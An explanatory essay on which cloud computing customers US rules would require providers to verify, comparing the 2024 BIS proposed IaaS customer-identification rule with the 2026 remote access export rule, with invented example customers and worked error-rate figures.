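# Which cloud customers should have to prove who they are

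## What customer verification at a cloud provider involves

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. The customer pays by the hour or the month for processing power, storage or network capacity. A company that rents out processing power is called a compute provider, whether it is a large cloud company or a small firm with a few racks of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Customer verification means that the provider establishes who is renting. Banks have long had a duty to verify their customers, known as "know your customer" (KYC). Since 2021 the US government has considered a similar duty for cloud companies, and the hardest part of designing it is deciding whom to include.

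The American proposals concern one kind of cloud service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent servers, storage or networking and run software of their own choosing on them. IaaS attracts attention because of that free choice. Someone who rents an email service can send email, while someone who rents a bare server can run an online shop, crack passwords or train an AI model, and these uses can be hard to tell apart from outside the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, defined the category broadly in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It included free trials, slices of a shared machine, whole machines for a single customer, and even proxy services and content delivery networks. It left out domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

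### The rental chain

There can be five or six parties between a chip and the person who uses it. One party owns the chips, and a data center operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud company sells access, and a reseller may rent capacity from it and rent that capacity to others. The account holder is the person or business named on the account. The actual user is whoever directs the work that runs on the machines, such as an employee of the account holder, a client or a parent company abroad. One large firm often owns the chips, runs the data center and sells access, and many customers buy without a reseller. But when the chain is long, each party tends to know its direct customer and little about anyone further along.

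*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as using chips in another company's data center without receiving any chip, software or technology. Export controls traditionally apply to things that move, but renting involves no shipment at which an official could ask who the recipient is. A party in the chain that provides the access therefore has to make any identity check.

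Cloud providers currently differ in how much information they ask customers for. Companies and other respondents told BIS in 2021 that providers collected no uniform set of data at sign-up, and that the usual minimum was an email address and a payment method. These show only that someone has access to the mailbox and that the payment method works. BIS wrote that it believed many providers already collected much more, including names, postal addresses and telephone numbers.

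### Identification, verification and screening

People use "KYC" loosely for three separate steps. To distinguish them, suppose that Harrow Point Analytics, an invented customer that describes itself as a Singapore company, applies to rent a large cluster of GPUs for three months.

To identify a customer, the provider first collects the company's name, address, telephone number and means of payment, and logs the IP addresses its staff use to manage the account. At this stage, all the information except the log is self-reported.

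Verification means checking those details against documents or independent records. The provider might look the company up in Singapore's business register and ask the director who opened the account for a passport. BIS proposed that a provider should be able to "form a reasonable belief about the true identity" of the customer, using documents, other means or both. Each provider would also have to decide beforehand whether to respond to a failed check by refusing the account, watching it more closely while trying again, or closing it. Harrow Point passes because the company exists, the address is right and the director is who he claims to be.

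Finally, the provider screens the customer by comparing it with lists or criteria of restricted persons. Harrow Point is on no sanctions list, but its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of corporate control, has its headquarters in Shanghai. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the US interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" can require a license when a data center gives a company with such a parent access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, the export-control measure of computing power summed over a group of chips. Harrow Point's access may therefore require a license, even though the company told the truth throughout and proved it.

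A thief who signs up with a dentist's stolen details will pass screening if the dentist is on no list. Screening is therefore only about as reliable as the verification before it. Verification without screening doesn't stop anyone on a list, but it leaves a record that an investigator can follow later.

### Two purposes that need different customers

Governments want such records for two reasons, and much of the disagreement about coverage comes from running them together.

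The older reason for verifying customers is to trace malicious cyber activity. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers in the United States because an American internet address makes their traffic look domestic, and that the law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks. BIS said investigators struggle because intruders drop the rented server after an attack and quickly take another. If the intruders rented through a foreign reseller that kept no record of its customers, a court order to the reseller produces nothing. Identifying and warning the victims also becomes harder.

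A server for this sort of work can be small, cheap and short-lived. A duty that exempted small accounts would not cover many of the accounts that investigators most want to trace, so it makes sense that the BIS definition includes free trials.

The newer reason for verifying customers is to control access to large-scale AI computing. A company or government that cannot lawfully buy the most advanced chips might rent them instead. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy those chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve that demand. Small accounts matter little here because no one trains a leading AI model on one rented server, though a customer could in principle spread one large job over many places. The remote access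 rule addresses part of that problem by adding up the capacity of linked data centers that share work.

The two kinds of customer also behave differently. The hacker hides who he is, so verification is the difficult step. A Chinese technology company that rents a cluster in Malaysia, believing the deal is lawful, has little reason to give a false name. A provider can verify the company's identity in an afternoon. The harder step is screening, which involves finding out who owns the company, where its parent company is based, and how much computing power it is getting.

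In the United States, BIS has proposed combining customer identification with monitoring of AI models. Providers would have to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and the proposal defines the models of concern by their possible use in cyberattacks, for example in finding software vulnerabilities or deceiving people into giving up passwords. The two requirements could be adopted separately. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the customer identification requirement an important step despite its limitations, but advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until US allies had agreed to complementary rules.

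### Three answers to the question of whom to cover

A government can require providers to verify only their foreign customers. This suits a law about foreign threats and spares domestic customers the trouble. But it risks missing foreign customers who pass for domestic ones, along with every domestic customer who does harm. It is also awkward to carry out, because the provider must sort customers into foreign and domestic before verifying any of them.

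A rule that requires verification above a threshold of computing power covers anyone who rents a lot of it, from any country. This suits the AI purpose well but the cyber purpose badly, because a hacker's small server falls below the threshold. A customer can also avoid verification by keeping each rental below the threshold, unless someone adds the rentals together.

If providers must verify every customer, no one can avoid the check by claiming the right nationality or renting only a small amount. But the errors would mostly affect honest customers, some of whom lack the documents or have a name or address that doesn't match a database. Every provider would also hold identity records that thieves would want. BIS anticipated some of these problems even for its narrower proposal, which would have required providers to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed the check.

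BIS reported that respondents to its 2021 consultation "generally supported" verifying all prospective customers, although the government had asked only about foreign ones. This is weak evidence of what the industry wants, because there were only 21 responses and many respondents also asked for better police access to domain registration records, which is not an obvious priority for a cloud company. The Record later described cloud companies as vehemently opposed to verification, on the grounds that it would be costly and that capable attackers would fool them with fake identities.

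That last objection applies to all three kinds of coverage. Some of the 2021 respondents also raised it, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It shared the government's goal but expected the proposed means to be ineffective. The objection is strong when the adversary is a well-funded intelligence service. It is weaker when the adversaries are less patient criminals, whom an extra hurdle may deter, and weaker still for AI computing, where the customers in question often have not been hiding.

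A government also doesn't have to cover the same customers at all three steps. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have identified every customer, verified only the foreign ones, and reported only those foreign customers whose transactions could let them train a large AI model of the kind described above. Verifying a group of customers may be too costly even if identifying them is tolerable.

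### How the American proposal came about, and where it stands

The legal basis for requiring US cloud providers to verify customers is a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity originating or directed from abroad. On 19 January 2021, President Trump built on that declaration with *Executive Order 13984* (2021), directing the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would require US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The requirement was limited to foreign customers because the emergency covered only foreign threats, not because domestic accounts had been found safe.

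The Commerce Department began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule. It published the notice on 24 September 2021 and received the 21 comments. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that added two duties to the plan. US providers were to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models and to ensure that their foreign resellers also verified customers.

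On 29 January 2024, BIS published a single proposed rule to implement both orders. Its main requirement was a customer identification program, a written procedure that each provider would draw up for identifying and verifying its customers. Providers could design their own programs, subject to minimum requirements, and could apply for an exemption if they had good practices against abuse. The rule would also let the Secretary restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for persons in particular countries, after an investigation linked them to malicious cyber activity. BIS expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024.

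No final rule appears in the public record. In December 2024 the proposal was still on the bureau's regulatory agenda, a periodic list of rules in preparation, which the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reproduced in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). It was no longer among the proposed or final rules in the spring 2025 edition, according to the newsletter's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists the bureau's three most important rules, which cover AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not mention the proposal in its summary of the department's 2026 agenda for traders, even among the withdrawn rules, though such summaries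 leave things out.

Two public trackers of technology policy still list the proposed rule as unfinished. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* describes it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation" since the day comments closed. The proposal binds no provider today and is most likely dormant, meaning that the department never adopted it and no longer includes it in its public plans. The department may have formally withdrawn it during 2025, but neither the agendas nor the trackers confirm this or rule it out.

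Its legal basis has also changed. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which ended the instruction to write the AI reporting duty and the specific duty for foreign resellers. A presidential notice of 24 March 2026, which continued the cyber emergency for another year, lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and marks only Biden's order as revoked (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce could therefore return to the verification of foreign customers without a new order from the president. So far it has focused on export controls instead, through the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

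## What makes a cloud customer foreign

American rules on cloud customers define "foreign" in different ways, so an ordinary person or company can be foreign under one rule but not another. The 2024 proposed rule would sort customers by citizenship, residence, place of registration and physical location. The remote access rule sorts companies by where they are headquartered. Five invented customers help compare the two rules: a Chinese citizen living in California, a US citizen living in Shanghai, a Singapore company called Harrow Point with a parent company in Shanghai, a Delaware company with a foreign founder, and a Chinese firm that rents machines inside the United States.

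### Anyone who is not a United States person

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a foreign person is anyone who is not a "United States person". That term, which comes from Executive Order 13984, covers any US citizen, lawful permanent resident (green card holder), entity organized under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it (including foreign branches), or person located in the United States.

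The part of the definition based on location has the oddest results. A Chinese citizen living in California is a US person even if she is there on a student visa, so a provider would not have to verify her. If she moved back to China permanently and opened an account from Shanghai, she would be foreign. A US citizen living in Shanghai is still a US person because of his citizenship.

A company usually counts as foreign if it is registered outside the United States. Harrow Point is foreign because it is registered in Singapore, regardless of its Shanghai parent. An American bank's Singapore subsidiary would also be foreign, but a branch of the same bank would not. The Delaware company is a US person regardless of who founded it, but the proposal also covered beneficial owners, so a founder with a large enough stake might still have to prove who he is. The Chinese firm is foreign even though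 it rents machines in the United States, because only the customer's location matters.

This definition fits a law about cyberattacks from abroad reasonably well, because American police can question a suspect in California whatever passport she holds but can do much less about one in Shanghai. But it treats all other countries alike, so a provider would have to verify a Canadian dentist as well as an Iranian ministry.

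### Companies with headquarters in a restricted country

The remote access rule, which BIS announced on 15 November 2026, is aimed at a much smaller group. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export-control rules. Under that section, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centers in any foreign country. The requirement applies when the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" a company that is headquartered in a restricted country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one.

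Group D:5 contains 22 countries, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). China is the main target, and for export-control purposes it includes Hong Kong (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But the group also contains Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Cambodian telephone company that wanted to rent a large cluster in Japan would therefore fall into the same class as a Chinese AI laboratory.

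Citizenship and place of registration don't matter for this test. It covers a company registered in the Cayman Islands with its head office in Shenzhen. It doesn't cover a company run from Toronto by a Chinese citizen, unless the company has a parent in a restricted country. Individuals have no headquarters, so the test doesn't cover the Chinese citizen in California or the American in Shanghai when they rent for themselves. If the American runs a consultancy from Shanghai, the test covers the consultancy, even though its only owner is American.

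The words "to or for" extend the test beyond the company named on the account. They cover access through an intermediary, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), they also cover a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the machines to train or supply AI models for a restricted company.

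It is less clear how a data center should count several restricted customers. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one data center or across linked ones, which suggests adding the customers' access together. Katten writes of access for a single restricted company. Two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 7,000,000 TPP would exceed the threshold only if their access is added together, and a data center would then have to keep track of its smaller Chinese customers as well.

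Headquarters can also work in a customer's favor under the same rule. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks chips are too likely to be diverted from there to prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. So a German company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license that an American competitor there can avoid, though neither is a customer that section 744.24 is meant to stop.

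### Who needs the license

Section 744.24 applies to whoever ships the chips and whoever has them afterwards. Suppose a Malaysian data center bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and rented them to a German carmaker. The carmaker leaves, and the operator wants to rent the same chips to a company with a parent in Beijing. Although the chips stay where they are, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs a license if the rental exceeds the threshold. According to WilmerHale, this holds even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run.

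A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about such later changes, so the recipient can't easily claim not to have known about them. BIS can also tell individual companies in writing that they need a license for particular customers or destinations, and it will decide applications case by case.

Restricted companies can rent as much computing power as they like without a license if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that work, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Software that generates new content doesn't qualify.

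Under this exception, a Chinese retailer that rents a cluster to rank its listings is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it runs a chatbot on the cluster. A provider can't tell which of these is happening just from the customer's identity and ownership.

Data centers that served restricted companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, that period ends on 17 February 2027. The penalty for missing the deadline, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, is to "face future export restrictions". The wording requires data centers to have the license by then, not just to have applied for it.

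The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. Morrison Foerster and the second National Law Review article both give 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline, probably because the sixtieth day after publication, 18 January, is a federal holiday.

### What the supplier has to find out

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. A chip seller can't avoid the requirement by learning nothing about the data centers it supplies, because BIS expects it to obtain, and be able to produce, information about how those data centers check their own customers. In practice, the seller has to find out about those customers too.

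If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can rebut this presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. A data center with poor customer records may therefore struggle to buy chips, even if every customer is harmless. The rule thus gives data centers a strong commercial reason to verify their customers in countries where the United States could hardly require them to do so directly.

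The license requirement, though, depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the expected checks look at who owns or controls the customer. Note 3 to the new section, which the National Law Review quotes, says the checks should establish whether any person or company based in a restricted country does so, even indirectly. Ownership and headquarters often go together, but a customer headquartered elsewhere can have an owner in a restricted country, and a customer headquartered in a restricted country can belong to owners based elsewhere.

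If an investor in Beijing holds a small stake in a Toronto company with no parent, that stake does not mean the company needs a license, but a data center that follows Note 3 would still ask about it and record the answer. A company with its head office in Shanghai falls under the license requirement even if all its shareholders are in California, and a check of ownership alone would miss it.

BIS says the broader check is meant to prevent companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a business. That is sensible if a Chinese shareholder is treated as a clue. The stake in the Toronto company might prompt the data center to ask whether the company is run from Beijing, and a satisfactory answer would end the matter. But a nervous chip seller may not ask. It risks a violation if it wrongly accepts a Chinese-owned customer and loses only one sale if it turns away an innocent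 one, so sellers could easily come to refuse every customer the ownership check flags.

Jones Day describes the license requirement itself as covering entities located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from a restricted country. On that reading, the Toronto company might need a license if its Beijing investor had control, and the American's personal account in Shanghai might need one too, if an individual counts as an entity. The summary and preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) point to a narrower reading, in which the rule restricts computing power for companies headquartered in the restricted countries or with an ultimate parent there, and sellers consider ownership as part of their diligence. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight all describe the license trigger this way too, so the narrower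 reading is much better supported.

### The five customers compared

The table shows how each customer is classified if the rental is above the threshold and the customer rents for its own use.

| Customer | Foreign under the 2024 proposed rule? | Within the section 744.24 license requirement? | Would the expected ownership check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen living in California | No, because she is in the United States | No, because she is not a company | No |
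| US citizen living in Shanghai | No, because of his citizenship | No, but a company he runs from Shanghai would be | Only if he rents through a company that he owns or controls |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware company with a foreign founder | No, though the founder may need verifying as a beneficial owner | Only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country | Only if an owner or controller is in a restricted country |
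| Chinese firm renting machines inside the United States | Yes | No, because the section applies to data centers abroad | No, because the checks concern foreign data centers |

Only Harrow Point, the Singapore subsidiary, is covered in every column. The 2024 proposal handles this case most crudely, because it would treat Harrow Point exactly like a Singapore company with no Chinese connection.

The Delaware company shows how much the word "foreign" leaves out. If the founder is a French citizen living in Texas, neither rule gives a provider a reason to examine the company further, apart from his possible stake as a beneficial owner. The result is the same if he is a Chinese citizen living in Vancouver, because Note 3 concerns where owners are, not their citizenship. If he lives in Beijing and controls the company from there, the ownership check flags it, and the provider then has to decide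 whether the company's real headquarters is in Delaware or Beijing.

The 2024 proposal and the export rule differ most over a Chinese firm that rents cloud computing inside the United States. The firm is the clearest example of a foreign customer under the proposal, which isn't binding, but the export rule, which is in force, doesn't apply to the rental.

### The older test, and half of a data center

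The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that some remote access already required a license before November 2026. It bases this on section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, which comes from its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and took effect on 17 November 2023. That section requires a license to export advanced chips for an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, even if the entity itself is elsewhere.

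Companies had reason to wonder whether this license requirement still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that moved the requirement for some of the chips out of section 744.23, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement had continued all along and applied to foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Harrow Point would therefore have needed a license to buy the chips even before the remote access rule.

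Renting them was a separate question. BIS now reads the 2023 section as covering a restricted company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power. The test in the new section 744.24 is based on amount rather than share, and a customer can meet either test without meeting the other.

Suppose a small data center has 10,000,000 TPP and rents 60 percent of it to Harrow Point. The rental of 6,000,000 TPP is well below the new threshold, but the older section applies because Harrow Point is the primary user. If a large data center with 200,000,000 TPP rents Harrow Point 10 percent of its capacity, the rental of 20,000,000 TPP exceeds the new threshold, but the older section does not apply because Harrow Point rents far less than half of the capacity.

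The reading matters most for rentals that began before the new rule existed. BIS says companies that broke the 2023 requirement should report themselves voluntarily. The National Law Review calls this retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly address delivering computing power as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. BIS's position has some merit where a company built a data center for a single Chinese tenant, since the chips were then "for" that tenant in an ordinary sense. It is harder to accept at 51 percent, especially for operators that relied on what BIS had previously told the industry about cloud services.

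### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

BIS had previously told the industry that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of the department's powers, lets BIS regulate companies outside the United States that provide computing power, and notes that BIS had urged Congress to give it that authority by law. The firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule.

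BIS defends the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is most persuasive for new shipments, because an exporter is sending physical chips abroad and export rules have long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. It is weaker for chips already installed abroad, where BIS relies on treating a change of use as a transfer.

The case for calling the service a transfer seems weakest for services covered by the 90-day period. If a data center keeps renting the same chips to the same Chinese company as it did before the rule, it is hard to see what has changed, and therefore what has been transferred. WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition these licenses would provide relief from. The older section might supply one, but only where the restricted company uses more than half of the data center.

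The law that BIS had wanted is the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, which Li (2026) calls an "overwhelming majority" in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Senate bill is S. 3519. The act had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

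The act is meant to give the department authority over remote access, which would answer much of the legal objection to the rule in the future. But it wouldn't by itself establish which customers a provider has to check. Congress has described the purpose as restricting the access of "foreign adversaries", which matches neither of the existing tests. The phrase clearly covers fewer customers than everyone who is not a United States person, since no one considers a Canadian company an adversary. Harrow Point and the Chinese firm renting inside the United States look like intended targets. But the phrase alone doesn't establish whether a Chinese citizen in California or a Delaware company whose founder lives in Beijing is a foreign adversary, and BIS would still have to define that in a regulation.

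## Finding the foreign customers without verifying everyone

If a provider has to verify only its foreign customers, it must first work out which customers are foreign, and it has little more to go on than what applicants typed into a form. Honest foreigners, such as a Canadian dentist, will say where they live because they have no reason to hide it. But a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service will claim to be domestic if domestic customers skip the check, so the provider needs some other way to find customers like him.

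### What the 2024 proposal would collect from everyone

The 2024 proposed rule would have providers collect every prospective customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which the customer uses or manages the account. Providers would then verify the foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers because public comments convinced it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

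An account opened by a US person would be exempt from verification unless it gains a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resells part of it to a foreigner. Suppose a Texas software firm signs up as a domestic customer and a year later sells 30 percent of its shares to a Portuguese investor in Lisbon. The provider would then have to verify the investor, but the proposal relies on customers to tell providers about new owners.

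BIS describes the scheme this way in the preamble, the explanatory part of the document, but the regulatory text is stricter for Americans. It would require "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person. One clause exempts an account if the provider "determines" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. Another exempts it if the provider "verifies" this using the same methods as for foreigners, which means Americans would have to go through the same checks to be exempt.

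BIS wasn't sure the data would be good enough either. It asked commenters whether providers could use the data to tell foreign customers from American ones accurately, and what else providers should collect if not. It also asked whether providers should have to confirm the email address or payment method of every applicant, including Americans.

### What each signal shows

The easiest signal to collect is the customer's own statement about whether he is a US person. It will be right for nearly everyone who has no reason to lie, including many of the companies that rent large AI clusters. Prosecutors can also charge a customer who lies, though this hardly worries someone beyond the reach of American courts. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the whole program depends on malicious actors telling the truth about their identity, nationality and location.

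A billing address on its own is only the customer's claim. It becomes evidence if the provider compares it with the address the card issuer has on file. A match shows that the customer knows the cardholder's address, but a thief with stolen card details may know it too. Honest customers can also have a misleading address. An American who has lived in Shanghai for ten years may still get his bank letters at his sister's house in Ohio, and a Brazilian startup may pay its bills through a small office in Miami.

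The card number usually identifies the country of the issuing bank. Banks generally have to verify their customers, so the provider gets some benefit from the bank's check. That benefit is smaller with prepaid cards, which Voci lists among the tools that malicious actors use to hide their activity, and a stolen card identifies the wrong person. The bank's country also isn't always the customer's, since immigrants keep cards from home and foreign students open American accounts. A free trial, which the proposal would cover, may not involve a card.

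The provider can check that a customer controls a telephone number by sending it a code for him to type back. The country code shows where the number was issued, which may be far from where he is. Voci also lists internet telephone numbers among the tools that hide a user.

The provider itself records the customer's IP address, which gives a rough location for the connection and usually the right country. But a virtual private network (VPN) routes a customer's traffic through other machines, so the provider sees the address of one of those machines instead. Many people use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires it, so a foreign address may belong to an American in Denver. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain name companies, quoted a federal advisory committee's finding that most malicious actors route their activity through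 at least one intermediary. Foreign hackers also rent American servers partly to get an American address, so the IP address is least useful for detecting a hacker who already has one of those servers and can connect through it.

For foreign customers, the proposal would also require the locations where they will use the service. BSA (2024), a software trade association, called this impractical because a single customer may connect from dozens of places at the same time. The Consumer Technology Association (2024) argued that federal privacy law bars the government from making a provider log IP data without a court order.

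Providers can combine the signals, and a conflict between them is often more informative than any one signal alone. An American billing address with a foreign card and a foreign connection warrants a closer check. But adding signals helps less than it would if they were independent, because one stolen identity can supply a matching name, address and card. Five independent signals that each caught half of the people posing as domestic would together miss only about 3 in 100, and overlapping signals would miss more.

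When the signals conflict, the provider can ask for a document. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says few documents prove that someone is a US person (CDT, 2024). It names a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate, and rules out driver's licenses because foreign visitors can get them.

That is too strict for this proposal, under which presence in the United States is enough. But a Chinese student keeps her California license when she flies home, and since the definition sets no minimum stay, her status could change with every trip. Most of the signals will make the American in Shanghai look foreign, and he will need his passport to show that he isn't.

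### How the errors add up

These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose customers open 100,000 accounts with a large provider in a year. Domestic customers open 70,000 of them, and foreign customers who admit to being foreign open 29,700. The remaining 300 belong to impostors, foreign customers who pose as domestic. The provider verifies everyone who admits to being foreign and runs its signals on the other 70,300 accounts. The signals flag 80 percent of the impostors and, by mistake, 2 percent of the domestic customers.

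The second column of results changes one assumption: the signals catch only 20 percent of the impostors.

| Result | Signals catch 80 percent | Signals catch 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors flagged | 240 | 60 |
| Impostors missed | 60 | 240 |
| Domestic customers wrongly flagged | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Impostors among all flagged accounts | About 1 in 7 | About 1 in 24 |

Even with good signals, about six in seven flagged customers have done nothing wrong, because there are more than 200 domestic customers for every impostor. Providers should therefore ask flagged customers for proof of identity rather than refuse them service.

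The good signals still save a lot of work, because the provider verifies 31,340 accounts instead of 100,000. Fewer than one in a thousand of the accounts it leaves unverified belongs to an impostor. But the 60 impostors who get through are probably the most careful of the 300, and some of them will be the people the rule was written for. The signals flag the other 240, but the provider may catch fewer than that, because an impostor with convincing stolen documents may pass the check that follows.

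Which column is closer to the truth depends on who the impostors are. Eighty percent seems plausible for careless fraudsters and far too hopeful for an intelligence service. There may be no good measurement of either. The same advisory committee, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, reported in 2023 that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the tradeoffs in trying to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones. It concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition relies heavily on that conclusion, but a lack of studies is only a reason to be unsure about the benefit.

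### What the industry told the Commerce Department

In 2024, the trade bodies largely agreed that a duty to verify foreigners would turn into a duty to verify everyone. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argues most plainly that providers would have to verify every actual or potential customer, because they have no other way to learn who is a US person. BSA expected the same result and warned that staff would have to evaluate documents in different languages and look up the owners of every customer, however low the risk.

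These groups wanted BIS to narrow the rule or drop it, so they had reason to choose its most burdensome reading. Their claim is strictly true only if a provider has to be certain, whereas the proposal would require reasonable diligence and a reasonable belief. But a provider also has to consider penalties. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the possible civil fine at up to $250,000 per violation and complained that BIS gave no assurance about which checks would be enough.

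According to the Coalition, the department estimated that one check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. At that price, verifying the 68,660 accounts in the worked example that the good signals don't flag would cost about $2.7 million. Maximum fines for just 12 of the 60 missed impostors would total $3 million, so a cautious provider would verify everyone.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. BIS might not treat an honest mistake as a violation, and a full check wouldn't catch all 60 impostors. The Coalition thinks $39 is much too low, citing a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. A bank's review probably involves far more than opening a server account would, so the comparison is loose. But even at $500 a check, verifying the remaining accounts would cost about $34 million, more than the maximum fines for all 60 impostors.

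To remove the uncertainty, the Coalition asked for a safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect a provider from penalties. Services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses would be exempt. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as a US person if the customer signed up from an American IP address, had an American billing address, or certified that it was one. The provider would also need terms that let it suspend service for illegal use.

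In the example, this safe harbor would produce no false alarms but catch none of the 300 impostors, since all of them would certify that they are American. It would still identify the foreign customers who admit to being foreign, which has some value for tracking large AI rentals but almost none for tracing hackers. It is also hard to reconcile with the Coalition's own argument that determined attackers can easily mask their location or use stolen identities.

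The proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. CCIA and the Coalition also argued that if the only way to find the foreign customers is to verify the American ones, BIS would be regulating purely domestic transactions without authority from Congress. BIS could reply that it can't regulate foreign customers without asking all customers where they are from. That reply seems reasonable if customers only have to answer a question on a form, but less so if every American has to send in a passport and the provider keeps a copy.

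CDT expected many providers to keep copies of customers' documents, because an auditor might later ask how they knew a customer was American. Cloud companies would then have passports on file for people who are exempt from the rule. CDT worried particularly about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel often. It asked BIS to specify acceptable evidence and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a customer's status. BIS had already asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts held only by US persons.

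This looks like one of the easier problems to fix. Even for foreign customers, the proposal would let a provider keep a description of a document instead of a copy. A note that an employee saw a valid US passport on a given date would give an auditor something to examine but be of little use to a thief.

### Ways around the sorting problem

Verifying every customer would make the sorting unnecessary, but in the example with good signals, the provider would carry out more than 1,100 extra checks for each of the 60 impostors it had missed, and those with good enough stolen identities would still get through. Requiring this would also take an act of Congress if the trade bodies are right about the emergency powers law. Verifying everyone makes more sense if there are reasons to check domestic customers other than finding foreign ones.

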